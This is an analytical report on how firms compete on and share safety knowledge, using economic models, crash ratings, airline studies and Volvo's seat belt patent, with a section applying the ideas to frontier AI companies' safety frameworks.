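# Safety as a Selling Point in Cars and Aviation, and What It Suggests for AI Companies

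## What it means to compete on safety and to share it

Car makers advertise how well their vehicles protect people in a crash, while airlines almost never advertise how rarely they have accidents. Every new car in the United States must show its government crash-test rating on the window label. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes cars under a fixed protocol and publishes ratings of up to five stars. Its *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising & Communication Usage Guidelines* (2013) encourages manufacturers, dealers and advertising agencies to use the ratings in advertisements.

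In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the economist Ian Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, and observes that airlines usually do not even mention how their safety record compares with a rival's. They talk more readily about flying in general, which has become safer decade by decade and is less risky than travel by land. Yet they share incident data through joint schemes that their competitors learn from.

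Firms compete on safety, or practise safety differentiation, when they offer a different level of safety from rivals, or claim to, in order to win customers or charge more. They share safety when they let competitors use what they know about it, through publication, free licences, pooled data or private exchange. A firm that shares its knowledge loses its safety advantage once every competitor has matched it, but the hope of that advantage may be why the firm funded the research. When does competition on safety spread safety knowledge, and when does it lead firms to keep that knowledge private? The makers of the most capable AI models now face the same question. They compete for a safety reputation, meaning what customers, regulators, staff and the public believe about a firm's safety, whether or not anyone has measured it.

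### Five kinds of safety knowledge

What a firm loses by sharing safety knowledge depends largely on what it shares. A firm that shares a seat belt design loses something quite different from one that shares its file of near misses.

| Kind | Example | What a firm gives up by sharing it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The shape and anchor points of a seat belt | Sales it would have won as the only seller | Any competitor able to build it |
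| Test method | The speed, barrier and dummies in a crash test | The freedom to pick a yardstick that flatters its own product | Competitors, regulators and independent testers |
| Test result | A crash-test score, or the film of a failed test | Control over which results outsiders see | Buyers comparing products, and competitors looking for dead ends to avoid |
| Incident data | An airline's records of near misses | Silence about its own errors, which may then reach courts and newspapers | Firms that run similar equipment in similar conditions |
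| Working practice | How one maintenance shift hands an unfinished job to the next | Know-how that took years of trial and error | Organisations with the staff and discipline to copy it |

When most people think of a company sharing safety, they think of a design, usually Volvo's three-point seat belt. Designs are easy to share in one respect, because a competitor can look at a belt, see what it does and start work on a copy, and the obstacles are mostly legal.

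Test results are of little use without the test method. The web edition of NHTSA's guidelines allows advertisers to compare frontal crash ratings only between vehicles of the same body style and within 250 pounds of each other. Side impact and rollover ratings have no such limit. A buyer who saw only the stars could easily rank a small hatchback above a heavy pickup for frontal crashes, although the ratings do not support that comparison. NHTSA also publishes reports, photographs and video of individual crash tests in a public database, which a rival carmaker's engineers can open as easily as a car buyer can.

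Companies have an incentive to keep their private results secret, especially the bad ones. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, notes that "negative" information can have competitive value. A rival who learns that an approach failed saves the time and money of trying it. A company therefore has two reasons not to disclose a failed safety test, since the result would make it look bad and would help its competitors. This secrecy is bad for the public, because ten companies should not each have to discover the same dead end in safety work.

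Incident data differ from the other kinds because every competitor has some, and no one firm's share is very useful alone. Five airlines that have each seen the same odd instrument reading once may be able to tell, by combining their records, whether it is a fluke or part of a pattern, which none of them could do alone. A firm that shares incident records can expect similar records in return, whereas a firm that gives away a design rarely gets another design back. Firms that share records worry mostly about exposure, and they worry less if a trusted third party removes the names before anyone else sees the records.

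Working practice may be the hardest thing to share, even between willing partners. An airline can copy another's written rule that any mechanic may stop a departure, but copying the rule doesn't make its managers thank a mechanic who uses it.

### Measured safety and claimed safety

Firms compete on measured safety when an outside body tests their products by a common method and publishes the results. They compete on claimed safety when they describe the safety of their own products and customers have no practical way to check the description. A lot of advertising mixes the two, and NHTSA's guidelines are largely meant to separate them.

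A car maker with a five-star result may say that its car received the "highest" government rating, but NHTSA tells it not to describe the result as "safest", "perfect" or "best in class". Many cars can hold five stars at the same time, so they can all claim the highest rating. Only one could be the safest, and the tests do not show which one it is.

In 2013, Tesla promoted its Model S as the safest car in America, citing a 5.4-star government rating, as Claims Journal (2013) reported. NHTSA awards only whole stars, up to five, so the extra 0.4 was Tesla's own claim. In a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, the agency called the claim an example of the confusion that incorrect use of the ratings could cause. Because the agency had measured the car's safety, it could contradict Tesla with authority. It can also penalize misuse of its ratings by posting a "Buyer Alert" beside a car's ratings,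 withdrawing a manufacturer's permission to use them, or referring a knowing misstatement to the Department of Justice.

Airline passengers have no comparable score. Savage notes that independent statistical studies usually find no clear difference between the safety records of similar airlines in the same region, so even an honest airline with better training would struggle to prove that the training had made it safer. Conversely, he warns, an airline could cut its safety spending for a while and still present itself as no worse than the rest.

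Measurement also has a weakness, because it rewards only what it covers. NHTSA identifies several crash-avoidance technologies, including forward collision warning, as beneficial, but it does not let advertisers claim a star, or any part of one, for having them. The stars cover what happens in a crash and how easily the car rolls over. A manufacturer that cared only about stars would spend its money on those two things. Improving what a rating measures without improving what it leaves out is called designing to the test. Competition on measured safety is still usually the better kind, because a firm that wins it has at least changed the product.

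### Advertising, patents and secrets

NHTSA offers advertisers a stock sentence, instead of stars, for a crash-avoidance system it recommends. Advertisers can use it to state that the named model comes with the system and that the agency recommends it. A competitor who reads the sentence learns that the system exists, that a rival has got it working at a price buyers will pay, and that the rival thinks buyers care. This is useful, but the competitor doesn't learn how the engineers tuned the sensor so that drivers don't get annoyed and switch it off after a week.

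A competitor can then buy the car and take it apart to learn how it works. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets confirms that such reverse engineering is generally lawful. Selling a safety feature therefore involves some sharing. Advertising reveals that the feature exists, and the sale lets rivals learn whatever their engineers can work out from the car. The firm can still withhold two things that the law treats separately: the right to copy the feature, and any knowledge that the finished car doesn't reveal.

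A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of filing and only in the countries that granted it. In exchange, the inventor must disclose how the invention works. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents, the application must be clear and complete enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate the invention. Many countries publish applications 18 months after filing, so for most of a patent's life competitors can read how the invention works but may not sell it. They can also look for another way to reach the same result, which WIPO calls "inventing around" and counts as a benefit of the system. I am less sure than WIPO that this is a benefit in safety, because a workaround may protect people less well than the original.

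A royalty-free licence lets others use an invention without paying its owner, but it can still carry conditions and may leave out the know-how. Toyota's 2019 patent offer, an example from outside safety, had both limits. According to Autocar Professional's *Toyota offers royalty-free licences on 24,000 patents to promote e-mobility* (2019), the company opened its patents on hybrid and electric vehicle technology to other manufacturers that April. Toyota put the number at about 23,740 patents, free to use until the end of 2030, though each user had to approach the company and agree a contract. Toyota charged a fee for technical support, which included control guides and detailed explanations of tuning and was offered to manufacturers using its motors, batteries and control units. Toyota also announced the arrangement in a press release, so the sharing served as marketing.

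A looser promise can offer less than it seems to. Tesla has pledged not to enforce its patents against companies that act in good faith, but the law firm Murgitroyd's *Electric vehicle patent pledges* points out that Tesla says in its guidance that the pledge is not a licence or a waiver. A company does not count as acting in "good faith" if it asserts any of its own electric-vehicle patents against a third party. Anyone who hears that a firm has made a safety patent free should therefore check the wording of the promise.

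A trade secret, by contrast, is information that has commercial value because it is secret, that only a limited group knows, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Protection requires no registration and has no expiry date, but it ends permanently once the information becomes public. It also doesn't cover a competitor who works out the same thing independently or by taking the product apart. Companies often patent a device and, as WIPO observes, keep secret the know-how for exploiting it well.

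Of the five kinds of knowledge, the patent system forces disclosure mainly of designs, and of some test methods if they are technical enough to qualify. A firm can't patent a list of near misses, and many countries also refuse patents on commercial methods, which would exclude much working practice. For test results, incident data and working practice, the law rewards secrecy and offers no matching reward for publishing, so if firms share these things, they must have another reason.

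### The legal floor

Much of a car's safety was never open to competition, because the law requires it of every manufacturer. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*, each standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. Because the standards are public, every firm can know what the others must achieve, and no firm can set itself apart by merely meeting them.

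A manufacturer may exceed the minimum safety standards and tell customers so. For example, its car may stop in a shorter distance than required, or protect passengers in a kind of crash that no standard covers. The statute gives manufacturers a further reason to exceed the minimum, because complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. An injured driver can still sue the maker of a car that met every standard. The statute also gives rivals who want to cooperate on safety no special exemption from competition law.

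A regulator can raise the minimum safety standard by requiring a feature that one firm used to advertise. That firm then loses a selling point, and every firm's customers gain the protection.

### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Since September 2023 these companies have been publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon,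 and attach stronger safeguards to each. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's framework as its process for tracking and preparing for capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. The framework has two thresholds, High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them even during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to the company, Astra could break into a wide range of well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, and could do most of that work without human direction if it had suitable tools and access.

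Unlike car safety standards, these frameworks are written by the companies themselves, which can also rewrite them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between v1.0 and v3.4, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. However, the passage METR quotes on capability thresholds requires developers to describe the thresholds they use without specifying where those should lie, so at least on that point, the law sets a minimum only for disclosure.

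A framework is a way of sharing working practice, since any competitor can read it and borrow from it. So is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post on how the company contains models during research and monitors them in use. Customers and regulators also read such documents, which makes them a kind of advertising, and they are closer to claims about safety than to measurements of it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The typical company had not adopted these practices, although they were all public. The scores grade the documents, not the companies' models or conduct, and the assessment found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether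 a company had kept them.

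## What economic theory predicts

Standard theory predicts that airlines will compete on safety. Savage models this competition, then examines the model's assumptions to find out why real airlines mostly don't compete this way. The model can also help show what a firm loses by giving away safety knowledge, though Savage doesn't use it for that.

### Why rivals would rather differ

Two airlines fly the same route, which makes the market a duopoly, and one of them is safer. Savage writes $S$ for an airline's safety, so that $1-S$ is the chance of a crash, and labels the airlines $H$ (high) and $L$ (low). At equal fares every passenger would take the safer one, but passengers differ in how much extra they would pay for it. The symbol $\theta$ (theta) measures how much a given passenger minds being in a crash, in money. A passenger who values the trip itself at $v$ and pays a fare $p$ ends up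 with

$$U = v - \theta(1-S) - p$$

and chooses whichever airline makes $U$ larger. One passenger in the middle finds the two equally good:

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{p_H - p_L}{S_H - S_L}$$

Everyone with a higher $\theta$ flies with the safer airline, and everyone with a lower one takes the cheaper seat.

An airline pays both to prevent crashes and to cover the costs of those that happen. Prevention includes better pilots, more training and more maintenance, and each further improvement costs more than the last. An airline with very poor safety would gain financially by improving, because it would save more in crash costs than it spent on prevention. So even an airline that cared only about profit would not go below a certain level of safety, which Savage calls $S_{min}$. Above that level, further improvements cost more than they save, and the airline needs passengers to pay the difference.

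If two airlines must charge the same fare, as US airlines roughly had to before deregulation, each can win passengers only by moving its safety level closer to what most of them want, so both end up at the same middle level. If the airlines can then set their own fares but still offer identical safety, passengers choose on price alone. Each airline undercuts the other until fares just cover costs and neither makes a profit.

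If the airlines choose their safety first and their fares afterwards, they can see that price war coming and avoid it by being different. Savage assumes that everyone values the trip enough to fly and that passengers' values of $\theta$ run evenly from $\theta_{min}$ to $\theta_{max}$, a range he sets at 1. Each airline picks its most profitable fare given the other's. Neither wants to change when the fares are

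$$p_H = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(2c_H + c_L + (2\theta_{max} - \theta_{min})(S_H - S_L)\right)$$

$$p_L = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(c_H + 2c_L + (\theta_{max} - 2\theta_{min})(S_H - S_L)\right)$$

where $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of carrying one passenger. The last term in each equation contains the safety gap, and it explains why both airlines earn more the further apart they are. (For the cheaper airline that term is positive only if $\theta_{max}$ is more than twice $\theta_{min}$.) The less safe airline benefits from having a safer competitor, because nervous passengers go there and the two no longer fight over the same people.

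### What the leader loses by sharing

The numbers in this example are invented for this report and use arbitrary units. Let $\theta$ run from 0.5 to 1.5, and let the total number of customers be one unit. The leader is 0.4 ahead of its rival on safety and spends 0.30 per customer, while the rival spends 0.20. When the leader shares its know-how, the safety gap halves to 0.2 and the rival's cost rises to 0.22 per customer.

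| | Leader, before | Leader, after | Rival, before | Rival, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per customer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Price | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Share of customers | 75% | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Profit | 0.225 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

The leader loses more than half its profit but hardly any customers. Almost all of the loss comes from having to cut its price, because customers won't pay 0.60 when they can get something nearly as safe for 0.28. The rival also loses profit, even though it got the know-how for free, so on these figures it would do better not to use it.

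Every customer gains from sharing. Those who stay with the leader pay 0.16 less for the same safety, and those who stay with the rival pay slightly less for a much safer product. Customers gain about 0.157 in total, while the two firms together lose 0.134. Sharing therefore benefits society here by only about 0.02, and the rest of the customers' gain is a transfer from the firms. A firm that considers only its own profits would be expected not to share.

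So far, we have assumed that a rival's accident doesn't affect the leader. In practice it might, because an accident can frighten customers away from the whole industry, as some studies of airline crashes have found. If $S$ is the chance that a firm gets through the period without an accident, sharing cuts the rival's chance of an accident by 0.2. If each such accident would cost the leader $X$, sharing saves the leader $0.2X$ on average but loses it 0.127, so the leader gains only if $X$ is greater than $0.127/0.2 = 0.635$.

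That is nearly three times the leader's whole profit for the period before sharing, so a rival's accident would have to depress demand for years or bring in costly new rules for everyone, not just ruin one period's sales. A spillover can also benefit the leader, if frightened customers switch to it, which gives the leader another reason to keep its knowledge to itself.

In general, the leader gains from sharing when

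$$X \times (\text{fall in the rival's accident risk}) > \text{the leader's profit before sharing} - \text{its profit after}$$

The right-hand side has a simple form if the two firms' costs are equal. The leader's profit is then proportional to the safety gap, so giving away twice as much knowledge costs twice as much and also prevents twice as many accidents. The size of the lead drops out, and the condition becomes

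$$X > \frac{(2\theta_{max} - \theta_{min})^2}{9}$$

or about 0.69 with the values of $\theta$ used above. The threshold rises with what the keenest customers will pay for safety. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that safety-conscious customers will lead firms to share more, since those customers are what makes a lead valuable. They may also be the quickest to abandon an industry after an accident, which would raise $X$ as well, and the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

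When a rival copies the leader's safety design, the gap between the two firms closes, but sharing knowledge that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged. Pooled incident data can work this way. Prices in the model depend on that gap, not on how safe both firms are. Suppose two airlines pool their records of near misses and each becomes 0.05 safer at no extra cost. Their prices, market shares and profits stay the same, so pooling is worthwhile if one airline's accidents harm the other even slightly.

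The calculation covers only one period, but real firms meet year after year, and if one stops contributing, its competitors may stop too. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how reputation can make sellers keep their promises to buyers without a court to enforce them, and the same logic can hold among competitors. A firm might reasonably accept a loss of 0.127 today if its rival will have something worth contributing next year.

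Savage's model includes liability only as a fixed part of the cost of a crash, and the illustration does not include it separately. Higher damages would raise the minimum level of safety that any airline would choose, so they would probably narrow the gap between airlines and leave the leader with a smaller advantage to protect. They could also make firms more reluctant to publish failed tests.

The illustration also leaves out reputation. Customers, staff and regulators may think better of a company that gives away a safety invention, and this goodwill belongs on the left-hand side of the condition. If a rival's accident would cost the leader 0.4, sharing saves it 0.08, and goodwill worth 0.047 would make up the rest of what the condition requires.

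Reputation matters in another way, because customers pay for the gap they believe in, while accidents depend on the real one. Suppose that the leader shares its know-how and customers go on believing that it is 0.4 ahead. Its profit then rises slightly, to 0.235, because the rival now has higher costs and no one has noticed the improvement. So a firm with an old and solid reputation for safety can afford to be generous. (Its rival, paying for an improvement that wins it no customers, would need some other reason to adopt it.)

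### Why airlines end up alike

Savage lists six conditions that a market must meet before firms will offer different levels of safety. One is that customers must differ in how much they value safety. The less safe airline stays in business only if the most safety-minded passengers value safety roughly twice as much as the least safety-minded, with some adjustment for the difference in costs. Savage knows of no survey that has measured this for air travel, but he expects the condition to hold because people differ in whether they wear bicycle helmets, replace worn tyres and use pedestrian crossings.

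The information condition is the main problem. Passengers can compare fares and legroom in a minute, but they can't observe the chance that a particular airline will crash. Individual airlines crash so rarely that their recent record reveals very little, and a crash may be due more to weather or bad luck than to the airline. Passengers usually can't see training and maintenance procedures either. Even if they could, it might not help much, because according to Savage even safety professionals can't say how much those procedures affect the outcome.

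Airlines could tell passengers that they are safer, but he points out that the industry regards boasting about crash rates as unseemly, and that it might put people off flying altogether. At best, an airline hints at its safety, for example by praising its experienced mechanics. An airline that can't convince passengers it is safer can't charge them more for it, so it has no commercial reason to be safer than its rivals.

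The other conditions give airlines further reasons to stay close together:

- Passengers would have to act sensibly on good information. Some assume that a crash won't happen to them, so they ignore the lower risk and notice the higher fare.
- Safety would have to be a good way to stand out. Airlines also compete on schedules, service and frequent-flyer points, which customers can judge much more easily.
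- An airline would have to know what safety its money buys. An accident usually needs several layers of defence to fail at once, so a manager who removes one layer may see no effect for years.
- Regulation must leave room for differences. A legal minimum removes the least safe choices, including some that informed passengers might have accepted for a lower fare.

None of this explains why airlines are so safe. If passengers knew nothing about safety, every airline could cut costs until its safety reached the minimum. Savage answers that passengers can probably recognise a notorious airline even though they can't rank the respectable ones. He also cites a 1978 study in which commercial aviation scored highest for dread among 30 common risks, well above handguns and motorcycles. A high $\theta$ for everyone raises safety across the industry without giving any one airline a reason to stand out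 on safety.

Airlines that are short of money should be the most tempted to cut safety spending unnoticed. Savage reports that Nancy Rose studied 35 large scheduled American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that a fall in operating margin from the average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for small and middle-sized airlines, and a later study covering 1980 to 2002 found much the same pattern. Savage adds that it isn't always clear whether weak finances lead to crashes or crashes lead to weak finances. A Canadian study found that smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents, although its debt figures were closer to what theory predicts. Together, these studies are weak evidence that airlines in financial trouble skimp on safety.

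Savage does find competition involving safety where the difference is large enough for passengers to see. In Arnold Barnett's figures for 2000 to 2007, which Savage quotes, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries and about 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries. On long routes where airlines from both groups fly, a passenger can guess which is safer without statistics.

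Together with the sharing condition, this predicts fairly clearly that mainstream airlines have almost nothing to lose by helping each other, because they have almost no safety lead that passengers can see. Car makers with visible safety features and published scores have more to lose.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as an example to show how a market can deteriorate when buyers can't tell good products from bad. A seller who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

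In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer pays 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars are withdrawn and the average car left is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. Cars would still be sold if owners knew as little about quality as buyers do, so the market fails because owners know more.

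Akerlof argues that when buyers judge quality by a group average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group, and very little goes to the seller who provided it. If passengers judged airline safety this way, an airline that trained its pilots better would slightly improve the reputation of flying, and its competitors would share the benefit without paying for the training.

Whether customers can compare firms on safety affects both how much safety research firms do and how much of it they share. A firm whose customers can't distinguish it from its competitors has no premium to protect, so it loses little by sharing what it knows, and it benefits along with everyone else when average safety improves. But it also has little reason to pay for research. Customers who can see the difference give a firm a reason both to do the research and to keep the results to itself. Most remedies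 for customers' ignorance run into this problem.

Akerlof mentions several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees work well when a car won't start, but no refund makes up for a driver's death. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a survey of research on how buyers learn about quality, Dranove and Jin observe that warranties tend to cover narrow matters such as complete failure and may not reveal finer differences in quality. Brand names depend on customers being able to go elsewhere after a bad experience, but most customers of a firm that is careless about safety are never harmed, and some of those who are harmed die.

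Licensing and minimum standards keep out the worst sellers but don't help buyers choose among those who pass. A tester independent of the sellers can. Dranove and Jin trace Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, to a bureau that fire insurers set up in 1894. For a fee, it tested electrical fittings and reported on their safety, which let makers of good fittings distinguish themselves from the rest.

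### Why good firms should speak up, and why many don't

Sellers of good products will prove their quality if they can, and the same reasoning extends to sellers of worse products. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same logic, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

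In what economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose their quality, which leaves the second best as the best of the silent ones, so they disclose too, and so on down. Grossman's more surprising result is that even a seller with no competitors will disclose. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said, and a seller who knows this does best by telling the whole truth.

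*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide them but not misstate them. If the buyer can detect that he is hiding something, the buyer assumes it is bad, so the salesman discloses everything. On this theory, buyers would assume that an airline or car maker that never mentions safety is hiding bad news about it, and governments would not need to require disclosure.

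Dranove and Jin conclude that unravelling often fails in practice, and that outside bodies are therefore needed to measure quality and publish it. Unravelling fails when the theory's assumptions don't hold.

Buyers can treat a seller's silence as a bad sign only if they know the seller has the information. An apple seller can count apples, but a company that has never tested its car or AI model for a particular danger has no result to disclose. Buyers can't distinguish it from a company that ran the test and hid a bad result, so every company has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. The theory also requires claims to be easy to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's statement that its culture puts safety first is hard to verify in the same way as the doctor's.

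Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in fewer facts than the salesman has, and shows that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and discounts the rest, but doesn't learn what they are. A company with forty safety tests and a one-page advertisement is in the same position as the salesman.

Even free and truthful disclosure may not be profitable. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several qualities and customers want different things from them, a firm may choose to stay silent whether its product is good or bad. Savage's model suggests one way this could happen. If full information would show customers that two products are almost equally safe, publishing it risks a price war, and both firms are better off if customers remain unsure.

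When unravelling happens, firms disclose their test results but not the know-how behind them. Customers then have the information that Savage's passengers lack, which makes a safety lead more profitable. Better disclosure should therefore lead firms to do more safety work and to guard more closely the know-how that produces their results.

The law can later limit that advantage by raising minimum safety standards. Dranove and Jin note that the disclosure of cars' rollover risk that Congress required in 2000 helped bring about minimum rollover standards in 2005.

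### When a rating covers only part of safety

Outside ratings solve the problem of vague claims, but they have to measure something specific. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs, they argue, involve several tasks. If an employer pays for the task that is easy to measure, workers shift their effort to it and neglect the others, so the employer may do better with a weaker incentive or none.

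In a car market, buyers are in the employer's position and the car maker is in the worker's. Suppose a car maker has 10 units of money to divide between protection that a rating covers and protection that it leaves out, and spending $x$ on either kind prevents $10\sqrt{x}$ injuries. (These numbers are again the author's own illustration.) An even split prevents about 22 injuries of each kind, or 45 in all. If buyers then start to pay only for the rating, the car maker puts all 10 units into what it covers, which prevents about 32 injuries of that kind and none of the other. The number of injuries prevented by rated protection rises by 41%, but the total falls by 29%. The company would have to double its safety budget to 20 units to prevent 45 injuries again.

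The example is unfavorable to ratings because it starts with a car maker that was already dividing its money well when nobody was checking. A car maker that was spending nothing on safety would prevent no injuries before the rating and up to 32 after it. The two kinds of protection may also support each other, as when a stronger frame helps in crashes that the test doesn't include. Data are needed to show how far car makers design to the test. The theory predicts that a rating does most harm where firms already do good work that the rating doesn't measure, and that work competes with the rated work for the same money and engineers.

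Safety can be measured by results instead of tests. Deaths per mile flown or driven reflect every kind of protection at once, so a firm that neglects part of the job will eventually have a worse record. But results also depend heavily on luck. In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu study the choice between measuring results and measuring actions on the shopping site eBay, which in 2016 removed most customer reports from its criteria for top-rated sellers and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as shipping quickly. They explain that, in theory, measures of results are more relevant to customers but may discourage effort because chance affects them too. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a single airline's score would depend almost entirely on luck. A certificate based on training hours would avoid the luck, but it would bring back the problem that no one knows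 quite how much an hour of training improves safety.

Ratings that cover only some dangers also affect which safety knowledge firms will share. A company has most reason to guard knowledge that raises its score, because customers will pay for a better score than its competitors have. It loses less by sharing knowledge about unrated dangers, since customers aren't paying for that knowledge, but for the same reason it may have done too little work on those dangers to have much to share.

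## Case histories from the car industry

Volvo's decision to share its three-point seat belt seems to contradict the theory. Volvo had a better belt than its competitors and a patent that could have stopped them from copying it, yet by its own account it let every car maker use the design. If the theory is right, Volvo should have kept this advantage to itself, unless the advantage was worth less than it appears or Volvo gave away less than it says.

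### The belt and its patent

Nils Bohlin joined Volvo in 1958 from the aircraft maker Saab, where he had worked on ejection seats. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, the company's president wanted something better than the diagonal chest belts of the time. Their buckles sat at ribcage height, so they could damage soft organs in a crash.

Belts that joined a chest strap to a hip strap already existed, but Bohlin thought them badly anchored. He explained in *Safety belt*, the American patent on his design, that they put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend forward or come loose even in a slow collision. They also pressed down on the wearer's spine. He anchored his belt to the car instead, at one point behind the shoulder and one on the floor on each side of the seat. A single strap ran from the shoulder point across the chest, through a hoop at the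 floor on the far side, and back across the hips. Because the strap could slide through the hoop, one adjustment tightened both parts, and the wearer could fasten it with one hand.

Little of this was new in itself. Bohlin (1977) pointed out in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* that a Frenchman had patented a harness with lap and chest straps in 1903. Roger Griswold and others received an American patent on a combined shoulder and lap belt in 1955, according to the law firm Suiter Swantz IP, and Bohlin's own patent lists theirs among earlier work. Volvo says Griswold's straps formed a Y. Bohlin's formed a V with its point at the floor beside the seat, which kept the buckle off the body and the hip strap low. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether his invention was unique, because another three-point belt already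 existed.

Volvo calls the belt a demonstration of "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". *The three points that saved one million lives*, from Volvo Group, which makes Volvo trucks and buses, adds that someone had presented a prototype belt to Volvo, which gave it to Bohlin to perfect. So Volvo's patent covered a very good improvement. A competitor who couldn't use it could have looked for another arrangement of straps, so the patent was probably worth less than one on the whole idea of a three-point belt.

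### What Volvo offered

Volvo applied for a patent in Sweden on 29 August 1958 and in the United States on 17 August 1959. The US Patent Office granted patent 3,043,625 on 10 July 1962, with Bohlin as inventor and Volvo as owner.

Volvo has described what it did with the patent in several ways. Its page on the belt's history says it "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* says the company waived its patent rights, *Safety is in our DNA* says it shared the patent, and *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* says it gave the patent to the world for free. Volvo Group says the industry could use the belt without payment or claims. The Volvo Owners Club calls it an "open patent", as does Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*, which adds that Volvo did not pursue royalties.

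As with Tesla's patent pledge, the exact wording matters. A company that makes a patent available may still charge for it, and a company that has never charged hasn't promised that it never will. A cautious competitor might not mass-produce cars on that basis. None of Volvo's accounts cites a licence, a letter to another manufacturer, a newspaper report from the time or a court record. They don't name a company that took up the offer or give the terms it accepted. The claim that Volvo charged nothing therefore rests on Volvo's word and on writers who repeat it.

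Volvo had no US patent to waive until July 1962, so the most it could have offered American manufacturers in 1959 was a promise about a future patent. It also didn't own Griswold's patent, so its permission alone may not have allowed manufacturers to make every kind of three-point belt.

In his 1977 review, Bohlin lists the features that were once unique to Volvo, including the low buckle fixed directly to the car, and says that many other manufacturers had since adopted some of them, "partly due to regulations". He doesn't mention a free patent, but this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because he was writing about injuries for a conference on accident medicine and had no particular reason to discuss licensing. It is quite possible that Volvo never charged anyone, and that later writers made this sound more deliberately generous than it was.

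If Volvo did give the design away, it may not have lost much. In the model from the previous section, a safety lead is valuable only if customers will pay for it. Volvo says customers at first resisted the three-point belt, partly because the older two-point belt had protected people poorly and been awkward to use. In the mid-1960s, only 25 to 30% of people in the front seats of Volvos in Sweden wore the belt. In return for the patent, Volvo gained a reputation for generosity that it still promotes more than sixty years later.

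### Free design or legal requirement

Volvo Cars credits its patent waiver with saving an estimated one million lives. That figure includes everyone the belt has saved. An estimate for the waiver alone would leave out people who would have had a good belt anyway, because their car maker would have paid for a licence, found another design or been required by law to fit one.

Sweden is the best example of voluntary seat belt adoption. The German patent office (DPMA) reports in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* that more than three-quarters of new cars there had seat belts by 1961, though not all of these were three-point belts. Bohlin writes that Volvo's earlier diagonal belt, developed with the Swedish roads authority, soon became popular in most makes of car sold in Sweden.

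German manufacturers had access to the same design, but the free patent had much less effect in Germany. Belts became compulsory in new German cars only in January 1974. Drivers had to wear them from 1976, but the wearing rate stayed at around 60% until August 1984, when a fine of 40 marks raised it above 90%.

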